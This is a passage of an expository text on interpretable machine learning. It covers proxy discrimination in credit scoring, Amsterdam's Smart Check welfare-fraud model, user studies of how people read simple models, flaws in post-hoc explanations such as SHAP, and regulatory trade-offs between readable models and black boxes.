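The last row illustrates Kleinberg and Mullainathan's other main result. Among people with the same savings, the two groups repay equally often, so a lender that knew an applicant's savings would learn nothing more from their group. If the card ignores savings, a lender that cares only about repayment has a reason to discriminate, because group A repays 90% of the time and group D 80%. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this happens whenever a model ignores group and lumps together applicants of different value.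 In the omitted variable formula, dropping savings gives group membership a weight of 10 points, which any feature correlated with group can pick up.

A possible parallel comes from laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after such laws took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see an applicant's record relied more on race.

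The theorem gives less practical support to complex models than it seems to, because it does not guarantee that replacing a short card with a race-blind black box would help the disadvantaged group. The rule in the second row ranks a saver from group D above a saver from group A with an identical file, and the improvement in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's worked example does the same. US law forbids lenders to do this by race. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that the groups may instead reflect geographic or educational disadvantage, which schools and employers are often allowed to consider. But if the lender must ignore group, the obvious way to make the card more complex is to add savings, which cuts group D's loans from 50 to 25.

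A complicated model, like a readable one, treats different people as if they were the same when it ignores group membership and lacks an important feature. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that readable rules may be easier to audit, a benefit their two measures don't include.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, and the city wanted fewer people to go through this. It chose an explainable boosting machine, the popular kind of GAM, so that staff could see how each feature affected the score. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained versions of the model and test results from the city. The fullest accounts are Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and the Pulitzer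 Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Smart Check used 15 features, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they could act as proxies. But it trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and admitted that their labels were open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of some group, the model could learn to flag that group too often. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

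Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch citizens on the first three measures and against Dutch citizens on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. When it tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants, non-Dutch citizens were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were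 14% more likely than women. Caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens.

The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap between the two groups in the last row of the table grew, as did a gap that disadvantaged full-time parents. No adjustment could have satisfied every measure, since some conflict whenever groups really differ in how often they need investigation.

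In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than non-Dutch citizens. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte. The city went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found they were biased too.

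Anyone with the model could plot its curves and confirm that none was for nationality, but the plots did not show that it would wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as others. The city found this out only by counting the model's mistakes in each group. With new applicants, the corrected model flagged many people and its bias reversed, much as Gillis and Spiess's forest gave different results in different parts of Boston. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain why the model flagged so many people, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Some of the reversal may have been chance, since there were so few applications.

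The evidence has limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned only totals. The city also couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results. But *Applied and Filtered* (2026) finds that independent evaluations of working public-sector systems are still comparatively rare. The entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* now lists the model as out of use, but still describes it as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

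### What a readable formula adds to an audit

Defenders of simple models can reply that people need to see a suspect feature before they can contest it. Amsterdam, for example, showed its plans to the Participation Council, a committee that included people on benefits. The council's feedback led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, as the Pulitzer Center article reports. The council later asked the city to abandon the whole project, but the city went ahead. Council members didn't need error statistics to object that a feature was unfair. Similarly, anyone who knows that an Austrian system for sorting unemployed people used gender and care obligations can challenge those choices directly.

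A linear model has another advantage once an outcome test has found a gap. The difference between two groups' average scores splits exactly into one part per line:

gap = Σ wⱼ × (average of xⱼ in one group − average of xⱼ in the other)

Suppose 22% of recent migrants and 20% of other applicants have a late payment, while 25% and 30% have high balances. With the earlier figures of 71% and 12% for a short stay, the loan card's gap works out like this:

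| Line | Points | Difference between groups | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 2 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| High balances | 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Short stay | 1 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Total | | | +0.59 |

(The shares for a short stay differ by 0.60 before rounding.) The lender can see that nearly all of the gap comes from the address line, and can check how much accuracy it would lose by removing that line. The same calculation works for the curves of a GAM, but a random forest has no such simple breakdown. The calculation requires knowing each applicant's group, which the card doesn't contain. It also explains the gap only for this card. Another card that predicts equally well might produce a similar gap through different lines.

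### Training with the protected characteristic

Some researchers think the best way to remove proxy effects is to include the protected characteristic when fitting the model. Žliobaitė recommends doing this and then replacing the characteristic's term with the same constant for everyone. In the loan example, the weight on a short stay falls back from 4.6 to 1, and the protected characteristic's line disappears from the card. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) calls a similar procedure "train then mask". Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, report that their version eliminates proxy effects and predicts better than a model that leaves out the contentious features.

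Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, tested two corrections of this general kind on pretrial detention data from New York City. The commonly used algorithms all exclude race, but nearly all of their inputs are correlated with it. Both corrections substantially reduced the number of Black defendants that the algorithms would detain.

Whether the correction is fair depends on why the groups differ. In Žliobaitė's example, prejudice lowers immigrants' pay, so a formula that ignores the 500 penalty is clearly better. In the loan example, recent migrants do default more often. If the lender replaces the migration term with its average of 1.1 points, it will predict a risk of about 8% for migrants with a short stay, although 15% of them default. The lender would have to accept the extra losses or charge all its borrowers more. Some people will think equal treatment justifies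 this, but they can't settle the question from the data.

A lender could go further and use the protected characteristic in the predictions themselves, to correct a feature that measures one group badly, as in the example of the biased interviewers. Gillis and Spiess suggest that credit scores may understate how reliable minority borrowers are, because the agencies treat loans from finance companies less favorably, and these borrowers use such loans more often. An algorithm given an applicant's race could put less weight on the score where it is less informative.

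Training with the characteristic can also produce unreliable weights when a lasso selects the features. *Challenges to eliminating protected characteristics from credit decisions* applies the method to American mortgage data. Small amounts of noise changed which features the lasso selected, so the weights left after the correction were not reliable estimates of each feature's own contribution. The method makes most sense for an ordinary regression with a few well-chosen features.

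The law may be a bigger obstacle. A lender that feeds race into its predictions risks a claim of disparate treatment, even if minority applicants benefit. A lender that uses race only in training can say that it treats every applicant alike. But the regulation forbids taking race into account in "any system" of evaluation, and a court might decide that this covers training. Public bodies also face a constitutional problem. According to Dobbie and Yang, the mainstream legal view is that using race in a predictive algorithm may violate the Equal Protection Clause, which requires states to treat people equally. They disagree, and argue that their corrections serve the clause's purpose better than leaving race out.

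Many lenders also lack the necessary data, because the law generally doesn't require them to record race outside mortgages. Gillis and Spiess's stress test partly avoids this problem, because the regulator's sample would include race but the lender's formula wouldn't use it. But the test needs a regulator that wants to look for unequal outcomes, and *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) describes the current American administration as trying to dismantle fair lending regulation.

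## What experiments show about people reading simple models

Most of the misreadings described so far are ones that a reader could make. Experiments can show whether people do make them, and whether seeing inside a model helps. These experiments measure different things, which are easy to mix up. Suppose a loan officer uses the three-line card. A researcher could test any of these:

- whether the officer can predict what the card will decide
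- whether the officer follows the card when it is right
- whether the officer overrules the card when it is wrong
- how well the officer feels they understand the card

Someone can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another. An officer who adds up Ana's points correctly may still not notice that a clerk typed in the wrong credit limit. Lipton's simulatability covers only predicting the model's output, while Rudin's case for simple models depends much more on people catching mistakes.

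### Apartment prices in New York

The most thorough evidence comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018). They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants used a linear model to help them estimate what apartments on the Upper West Side had sold for.

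The researchers varied how they presented the model. Some people saw a model with two features and others saw one with eight. Within each group, some saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000, so differences in behavior had to come from the presentation. The two-feature model was

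price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Both models explained 82% of the variation in prices.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited on Mechanical Turk practiced on ten apartments and saw the real price after each one. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group did the same task without a model.

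People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at predicting its output, as the researchers had expected. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Adjusting the model's prices made their estimates less accurate on average. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a gap of at least $50,000, so the experiment could have missed a smaller benefit.

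The people who saw two weights said they trusted the model's predictions more, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their estimates showed no sign of this extra trust, and the difference in stated trust was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

People who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model and at estimating prices, and strayed furthest from the model's predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found this pattern after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons. They suggest that one of the weights may have put people off. The model lowered its price estimate for each additional room, to allow for the overlap between rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms, and readers may have thought this was a mistake. If so, a correct weight with an unexpected sign can make readers trust a model less.

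### The apartment with three bathrooms

The last two apartments tested whether people would correct the model when it was wrong. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the rest of the apartment is like. In the practice set, every apartment with two bathrooms also had two or three bedrooms, so the weight may include some of the value of a family-sized home. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the model prices at

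3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

With one bathroom, the same apartment would come to $816,000. Few buyers would pay another $700,000 for two more bathrooms without more bedrooms.

People who could see the model's weights corrected its inflated price for the apartment less than people who saw only its output, even though they could see what had inflated it. The apartment has no true price to compare against, but people who had no model valued it lower than any of the groups with one.

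The harm was fairly small. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' published variance figures imply that seeing the weights kept people's estimates about $37,000 closer to the model's $1.5 million. The lack of any benefit matters more for Rudin's argument. Anyone who read the first term of the formula and looked at the number of bedrooms could have spotted the mistake, but people who were shown the formula were no more likely to correct it.

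The other test used a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that had sold for $649,000, while the models predicted between $1.1 and $1.2 million. The results were less clear. Seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people's estimates were from the model's prediction, but people who saw them made estimates further from the sale price. People without a model were more accurate than people with one.

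### Why the visible weights did not help

The three later experiments changed the task in different ways:

| People | What the researchers changed | Did visible weights make people worse at correcting the three-bathroom price? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | Original version | Yes |
| 750 | Divided prices by ten | Yes |
| 1,000 | Asked for people's own prices before showing the model | No significant difference |
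| 800 | Warned half the people about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Dividing the prices by ten, which brought them close to typical American ones, tested whether New York prices had confused people. The gap was then about $7,000 on an apartment that the model priced at $150,000, a larger share of the price than before.

In the experiment with 1,000 people, participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model. Later they saw their first price again next to the model's and gave a final one. This let the researchers calculate a standard measure called weight of advice:

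|final price − first price| / |model's price − first price|

Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved a quarter of the way to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.25. People's weight of advice was about the same for the model with two visible weights as for the one with eight hidden weights. A black box labeled "Human Expert" had no more influence than one labeled "Model".

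Visible weights no longer made people worse at correcting the model's predictions for the odd apartments. Making their own estimates first may have led people to look at each apartment more carefully. But the researchers had also dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, so the first estimates may not explain the change.

Guessing the model's prediction first could have skewed people's own prices through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. In the first two experiments, that guess was still on the screen when people set their final price. People who knew the model's weights guessed its inflated price quite well. The others guessed too low, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, so they started from a more sensible number.

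The researchers' other explanation was information overload, meaning that the weights drew people's attention away from the apartment. They tested this in the last experiment, where they used only the two-feature model and stopped asking for guesses that could act as anchors. Half the participants saw a red message saying that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take this into account. The researchers also added a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at $1.14 million.

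Without the message, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated prices, as before. With it, people corrected both prices more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference, so anchoring on the earlier guesses can't be the whole explanation. Overload fits the results, but the experiment did not measure attention, and two weights and a constant are not much to take in. People who see that a sum adds up may also feel they have checked the price when they have checked only the arithmetic. A warning would help with that problem too.

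### Teachers and property workers

People on Mechanical Turk may know little about apartments, but for *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) recruited 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in real estate. The school group used models that predict whether a student will fail, and the real estate group used models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000.

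Each person used one readable model, either a linear formula or a decision tree, and one black box, in random order. The black box came either alone or with a chart from SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each feature raised or lowered a prediction. Everyone also saw a list of the features that most affected the model's predictions overall. They then predicted the model's output for one case and named the model's most important feature for another.

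The readable models had no significant overall advantage on either task. People were best at predicting outputs when the model was a black box, without SHAP in the school group and with SHAP in the real estate group. The linear formula was relatively poor for predicting outputs but good for finding the most important feature.

These results do not show that the two kinds of model are equally easy to understand. Each person did each task only once per model, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The black boxes also came with a list of important features, which a real black box may not have. People can also sometimes predict an output from what they know of the subject. For example, a teacher who sees that a student has failed courses before may guess the model's answer without knowing its formula.

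The tree did worst when people had to name the most important feature. They often chose the feature in the root question, or in one at the end of a branch, even though the list of important features showed otherwise. The order of the tree's questions apparently misled them, as McTavish and colleagues had warned it could.

Bell and colleagues note that this task asked for the feature most important to the model overall but showed people a single student or house. Some participants named the feature that seemed to matter most for that case, so the scores are probably too low. The wording was the same for every model, so it can't easily explain why the tree came last. It may have lowered the tree's scores more than the other models' scores, though, because a tree makes it easy to follow one case from the root.

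Participants said they were confused by about a third of the models they used. In the school group, the confused people were much worse at predicting outputs, except when they had the black box without SHAP. Bell and colleagues take this as a sign of information overload. But the exception is based on only 14 people, and people may have felt confused because they found the task hard, regardless of how much information they had.

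### What readers add to what they see

A reader also needs to know what a model or chart leaves out. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. About half read explanations of a decision tree, and the rest read about a logistic regression. Both models predicted the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index.

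Each person saw four displays, each for a different disease and patient:

- the model itself, as a diagram or as a formula with its weights
- a bar chart of how important each feature was
- a map of how the prediction changed as two features varied
- a sentence saying what change would have given a different prediction

For each display, people judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The display gave enough information to tell whether one statement was true, but not the other. For example, the bar chart showed how much each feature mattered but not in which direction, so people could not infer from it whether raising someone's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk.

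When the display showed whether a statement was true or false, 85% of people judged the statement correctly for the map, 68% for the bar chart, 53% for the sentence and 50% for the model itself. Guessing would give about 33%. Half the readers therefore misjudged a factual statement about a simple model they could see in full.

Participants did much worse on statements that the display didn't give them enough information to judge. They did best on the one about a different prediction, where 39% recognized that they could not tell whether it was true. The bar chart and the map were the easiest displays to understand, but people also tended to read too much into them. Xuan and colleagues had to write different statements for each display, which may explain some of these differences.

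People's confidence was a good guide to only part of their understanding. On statements that the display settled, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who were wrong. But on statements the display left open, people who invented an answer were more confident than those who realized there was none, significantly so for the bar chart and the model itself. A lender who asks customers whether its scorecard is clear could therefore get the most enthusiastic answers from people who have misread it.

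### Rules against weights

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether people understand rules or weights better. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared the two with 340 people. The researchers trained small neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six features each, then imitated each network with a decision tree, which gives rules, and a linear formula, which gives weights. Both imitations agreed with the network on 90% of the cases in the study. One group studied the tree, another the weights, and a third a mixture of the two. The study labeled the wines and mushrooms only "Type 1" and "Type 2", so people could not rely on prior knowledge.

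Participants first predicted the network's answer for 40 cases, sometimes while looking at the tree or weights and sometimes from memory. Those looking at the tree were right 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wines. From memory, both figures fell to 63.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. People who had studied the weights did about as well from memory as when they could see them.

Which format worked better depended on the data. For mushrooms, people with the tree in view scored 78.7%, compared with 65.6% for people with the weights. Bin Rawshan and colleagues point out that the mushroom data were less linear and that the mushroom tree was slightly smaller. For wines, people working from memory scored 72.3% if they had studied the weights and 63.9% if they had studied the tree.

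Researchers interviewed 24 students about how they used the models. Some multiplied the weights by the values in their heads and roughly added up the results. Others ignored the numbers and remembered only which features pushed toward which answer. That is easy to do, but someone who knows only the direction of each line on a scorecard will misjudge the close cases. Students reading decision trees had to remember the features, cut-offs and branches, and forgetting one cut-off could lead them down the wrong branch.

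Participants then tried to change the network's answer by altering one feature as little as possible. As in the experiments by Lage and colleagues, people found this harder than predicting an output. For wines, people who had studied weights succeeded 43.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for people who had studied the tree. For mushrooms, the difference was not significant.

The low score for trees is partly unfair to the readers. They could move a feature just past the tree's cut-off, as the tree suggested, and still fail because the network's boundary lay elsewhere. The same change would have worked if the tree itself had made the decisions. But some of the failures were probably the readers' fault. The study's computer model of how people reason suggests that in about 43% of trials, tree readers just repeated a change they had made before, which was quick but often wrong.

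*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), by the same team, tested bar charts that explain black-box models with 335 other participants. Some charts showed only how important each feature was to a prediction, while others also showed which answer the feature favored. People who saw which answer each feature favored all seemed to add up the evidence on each side, which is a sensible method. Among those who saw only importance, 37–39% did so, 22–35% seemed to ignore the chart, and a few mistook the importance scores for the features' own values. The team inferred these methods from people's answers and did not ask about them directly.

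Owners of simple models often summarize them in importance charts, as Xuan and colleagues did. A lender that replaced the plus and minus points on its scorecard with such a chart would remove the information that readers seem to use best.

### How far the results apply to professionals

Most of the people in these experiments were not professional users of models, and they had little time to learn. Participants in the first apartment experiment earned $2.50 each and practiced on ten apartments. The teachers spent an average of nine minutes on the survey, and their answers affected no real students. A radiologist or loan officer who uses the same score for years learns which cases it gets wrong, and has more reason to care about them.

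Other features of the studies make ordinary readers look better than they are. *Rules or Weights?* excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension test, nearly as many as it kept. On the other hand, some participants may not have been trying. In *CoAX*, random guessing best matched the answers of about 14% of participants.

A small study in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) suggests that training in machine learning does not remove the problem. It asked 25 people, 13 of whom called themselves advanced or expert in machine learning, how the time of day affects a model's predictions of bicycle rentals. The model was a GAM with extra terms for pairs of features, the kind that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. Each pair appears as a heatmap, a grid whose colors show the size of the effect, and the reader has to combine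 several heatmaps with a curve.

Participants answered 34% of the questions correctly with this model, and the advanced group did no better, at 31%. Scores rose to 54% overall and 65% in the advanced group with a new kind of model that replaces the heatmaps with separate curves, such as one for working days and one for days off. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the people who ran the study had designed the new model and did not vary the order of the two displays. But the low scores with heatmaps suggest that experts, too, can struggle with a model considered readable.

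The teachers and property workers knew the subject, and the 13 advanced readers knew about models. None of these experiments tested people who know both and use one model every day, such as doctors with a familiar risk score, so the results can't show that such people would miss the three-bathroom mistake. But they do show that we shouldn't assume people will catch it just because they can see the formula.

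Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the apartment formula to find its mistake. They looked at the weights, noticed that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed their odd apartments accordingly. They say this would have been harder with a black box. The pneumonia team found the asthma rule in much the same way. In both cases, experts were examining the model itself and had time to ask where it might fail, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

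The evidence supports Rudin's argument better for people who check a model before anyone uses it than for people who apply it to case after case. For the second group, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning people automatically about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until they want to see them. They tested the warnings directly, but wrote them themselves for apartments they knew were unusual. A real system would have to recognize unusual cases itself and would miss some.

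A lender could test its own staff in a similar way. During a training exercise, it could slip in some made-up applications that the card gets badly wrong, show the points to only half of the loan officers, and count how many of the mistakes each half catches.

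## Whether explained black boxes avoid these errors

Some critics go on from these errors to a conclusion about which models people should use. Their argument runs like this:

1. People who can see every part of a simple model still draw false conclusions from it.
2. So simplicity does not guarantee understanding.
3. So a simple model has no advantage over a black box with a post-hoc explanation.

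The evidence that people misread simple models is enough to show that simplicity doesn't guarantee understanding. But to show that explained black boxes avoid these errors, we would need to compare how often readers misread each kind of model. If half of readers misread a scorecard and two thirds misread the explanation of a black box, the scorecard is still the better choice.

Suppose the lender replaces its card with a model that averages thousands of trees over 500 features, and sends each applicant a SHAP chart of the features that raised or lowered their risk. Readers won't see the model's rules, so they can't lose track of them, but the other errors mostly remain.

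### Errors that explanations share

Card balances and minimum payments, with their correlation of 0.95, cause trouble for SHAP charts too. Suppose the black box uses only balances, and its score is simply the applicant's standardized balance. An applicant who is one standard deviation above average on both features scores 1, while the average applicant scores 0. SHAP divides this difference of 1 between the features by averaging over the order in which their values become known. It has two common versions:

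| | Balances | Minimum payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the correlation | 1 | 0 |
| Using the correlation | 0.525 | 0.475 |

In the version that uses the correlation, someone who learns the minimum payment first can already predict a balance of 0.95. Minimum payments get 0.95 if they come first and 0 if they come second, which averages 0.475, so almost half the credit goes to a feature that the model never uses. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) quotes a warning that TreeSHAP, a fast version for tree models, can credit features that have no influence on the prediction. The version that ignores the correlation is right about this model, but its chart doesn't show that an equally accurate model might have used minimum payments instead.

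Post-hoc explanations also assign importance to suppressors. Haufe and colleagues list popular methods that do this, including SHAP, LIME (which fits a small linear model around one case), permutation importance (which shuffles a feature and measures the loss of accuracy) and counterfactual explanations (which describe a change that would reverse the prediction). In the blood pressure example, the SHAP chart for a healthy 80-year-old would show +8 for blood pressure and −10 for age, compared with an average patient of 60. A reader could conclude from the −10 that old age protects against the disease, just as they could from the weight of −0.5. One common test of explanations deletes a feature marked as important and checks whether accuracy falls. It wouldn't catch this error, because deleting a suppressor does lower accuracy.

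Readers may be even more tempted to misread a post-hoc explanation as causal, because counterfactual explanations sound like advice. Like the card, they show only what would change the decision. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof that recommending effective actions generally requires complete knowledge of what causes what, which records alone can't provide.

Proxies are harder to find in the black box, because a chart of its top ten features won't show weak clues that identify a group only in combination. Leblanc notes that people mostly have to demonstrate fairness statistically, even for readable models. A regulator can count refusals and mistakes by group equally well for a card and a black box.

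### Explanations that do not match the model

Post-hoc explanations add a risk that simple models don't have. Ana may misunderstand what her 3 points mean, but those points did decide her application, whereas a chart explaining a black box can be wrong about how the decision was made. In an example Leblanc reproduces, researchers trained one network on handwritten digits with the correct labels and another with random labels, so the second learned nothing about how to recognize digits. A method that highlights important pixels produced similar pictures for both. Anyone who saw only the pictures could have believed that both networks recognized the shape of a zero.

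The lender can also choose among explanation methods, which often disagree. Haufe and colleagues warn that a company could use this disagreement to give whatever explanation suits it. For example, a lender that doesn't want to mention an applicant's address could look for a method that ranks the address low. With the card, the applicant can see the point for a short stay.

Even people who work with these methods often can't tell whether an explanation is right. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Fifteen said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had assumed that it matched the model or never tested whether it did. The 24 who had used a measure of feature importance named 16 different techniques. Most of the 34 still found the methods at least moderately helpful, though people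 with good experiences may have been more likely to answer.

Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, conclude in that survey that an explanation usually has to be faithful to the model but that faithfulness is rarely enough. The critics make a similar point about scorecards. Simple models still have the advantage on faithfulness, and people can also check them by hand and correct a bad line, such as the one about asthma in the pneumonia project.

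A black box might have an advantage if readers do better with less detail. In the apartment experiments, people who saw only a model's output sometimes corrected its worst mistakes more than people who saw its weights. But a lender can get this benefit from a simple model by hiding the points from loan officers while keeping them available to auditors. Accuracy is a better reason to use a black box, since each wrong refusal harms someone, even if the lender's letter explains it clearly.

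### When a regulator should allow a black box

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) works out when the gain in accuracy justifies the loss of transparency. In the paper's model, a lender builds a prediction formula, and a regulator with somewhat different aims oversees it. The regulator can either allow only simple formulas and dictate every weight, or allow any formula and set conditions on a short description of it. That description is a linear regression of the formula's predictions on a few features.

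Their main result depends on these assumptions:

- The lender wants predictions with the smallest average squared error.
- The regulator has its own ideal predictions and wants the lender's to be as close to them as possible, also in squared error.
- The short description is an accurate summary of the lender's formula.
- The regulator knows as much as the lender about how the features relate to default.
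- The regulator fully understands a simple formula.

Let L(x) be the lender's ideal prediction for an applicant with features x, and R(x) the regulator's. If the two disagree only about which applicants matter most, the regulator loses nothing by allowing any formula, because a flexible one can be right for everybody. If they disagree about the predictions themselves, allowing a black box is better for the regulator exactly when

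min over β of the average of (L(x) − R(x) − β·x₁)² < min over β of the average of (R(x) − β·x₂)²

Here x₁ stands for the features in the short description, x₂ for the features on the simple card, and β for a set of weights. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the description misses, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal that the card can't represent.

Some made-up numbers, based on one of their examples, show how this works. The regulator wants predictions that will hold in a recession, when people who can borrow against their homes default more often. In normal times these people default less often, and the lender cares mostly about normal times. The four kinds of applicant are equally common:

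| Ideal prediction of default | Regulator | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| No past default, no home credit line | 4% | 4% |
| No past default, home credit line | 10% | 2% |
| Past default, no home credit line | 20% | 20% |
| Past default, home credit line | 26% | 18% |

Suppose the regulator can follow only one feature and chooses credit lines. If it insists on a simple card, the best card predicts 12% for people without a credit line and 18% for people with one, and every prediction is 8 points off. If it instead allows any formula whose predictions average 12% and 18% for those two groups, the lender will still separate people with past defaults from the rest, and all four predictions will match the regulator's ideal.

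If the regulator follows past defaults instead, the best card predicts 7% and 23% and is 3 points off. A black box with those averages would keep the lender's 2-point discount for credit lines and be 4 points off, so the simple card is now better. Blattner and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators choose descriptions that focus on the likely disagreement. Popular explanation tools instead summarize a model's average behavior, which may leave out the disagreement.

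They also tested the idea using boosted trees (many small trees added together) with more than 500 features, on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card. Without regulation, the lender would approve non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Requiring a simple linear model cut the gap by only 1 point and made predictions considerably worse. A black box with a general description left a gap of 0.9 points, and one with a description focused on group differences left almost none.

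These results are a serious objection to banning black boxes in lending, but the size of the benefit depends on the simple model used for comparison, which was a linear regression on a few key features. A good scorecard or GAM might come closer to the regulator's ideal, which would make the right side of the inequality smaller.

Critics of simple models reject the assumption that the regulator fully understands simple formulas. But dropping this assumption doesn't clearly favor black boxes, because the regulator's description of the black box is also a short linear formula. If its features overlap, a regulator can misread its weights just as easily as the weights on a card.

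### Explaining a model that is already readable

Leblanc rejects the choice between readable models and explanations, arguing that readable models need explanations too. A formula doesn't show which past cases influenced it most, how important each feature is overall, or what change would reverse a decision. Leblanc illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that produce nearly the same regression line. In one the points follow a curve, and in another a single point determines the slope. Someone who has only the line can't tell which dataset it came from.

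Marques-Silva and Ignatiev reach a similar conclusion about trees and rule lists, whose paths often contain conditions that play no part in the decision. Explanations of readable models are also safer, because a reader can check them against the model. If a chart attributed Ana's refusal to her address, she could see on the card that six years at one address adds no points. Leblanc also cites evidence that different measures of importance disagree less when a model has fewer features. The argument is strongest for questions about the model. A SHAP chart of the blood pressure formula wouldn't help a doctor who misreads the role of age.

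### Publishing coefficients beside a network

Some researchers try to combine readable coefficients with the accuracy of a neural network. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, present a credit model of this kind:

log-odds of default = (b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) + network(x)

Without a further rule, the network could also represent some of the linear effects, which would make the published coefficients arbitrary. The findr method prevents this by removing from the network's internal features everything that a linear formula on the same inputs could express. The coefficients then capture all the linear effects, leaving only curved effects and interactions between inputs to the network. The variation in applicants' scores also divides into two parts that don't overlap, so a lender can report the share that comes from the coefficients.

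They tested findr on eight public credit datasets. Accuracy here is again how often a model ranks a defaulter as riskier than someone who repaid:

| Dataset | Score variation from coefficients | Decisions that change without the network | Accuracy of logistic regression | Accuracy of findr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 40% | 3.4% | 66.9% | 85.0% |
| Taiwan | 53% | 8.4% | 72.2% | 77.4% |
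| UK Credit | 75% | 0.0% | 71.2% | 72.2% |
| Vehicle Loan | 81% | 0.4% | 63.1% | 64.1% |
| MyHome | 94% | 2.2% | 61.5% | 61.6% |
| PAKDD 2010 | 95% | 2.8% | 58.2% | 58.7% |
| South German | 96% | 3.0% | 81.8% | 82.3% |
| Thomas | 98% | 0.5% | 58.9% | 59.7% |

The network improves accuracy most on the datasets where the coefficients explain the least variation. In the last four datasets, the coefficients account for nearly all the variation, but findr gains less than one point over logistic regression, so a lender could publish the logistic regression instead. In the first two, the gain is large, but about half or more of the variation comes from the part of the model that nobody can read. Medina-Olivares and colleagues did not compare findr with a GAM, which might have closed some of the gap while staying readable.

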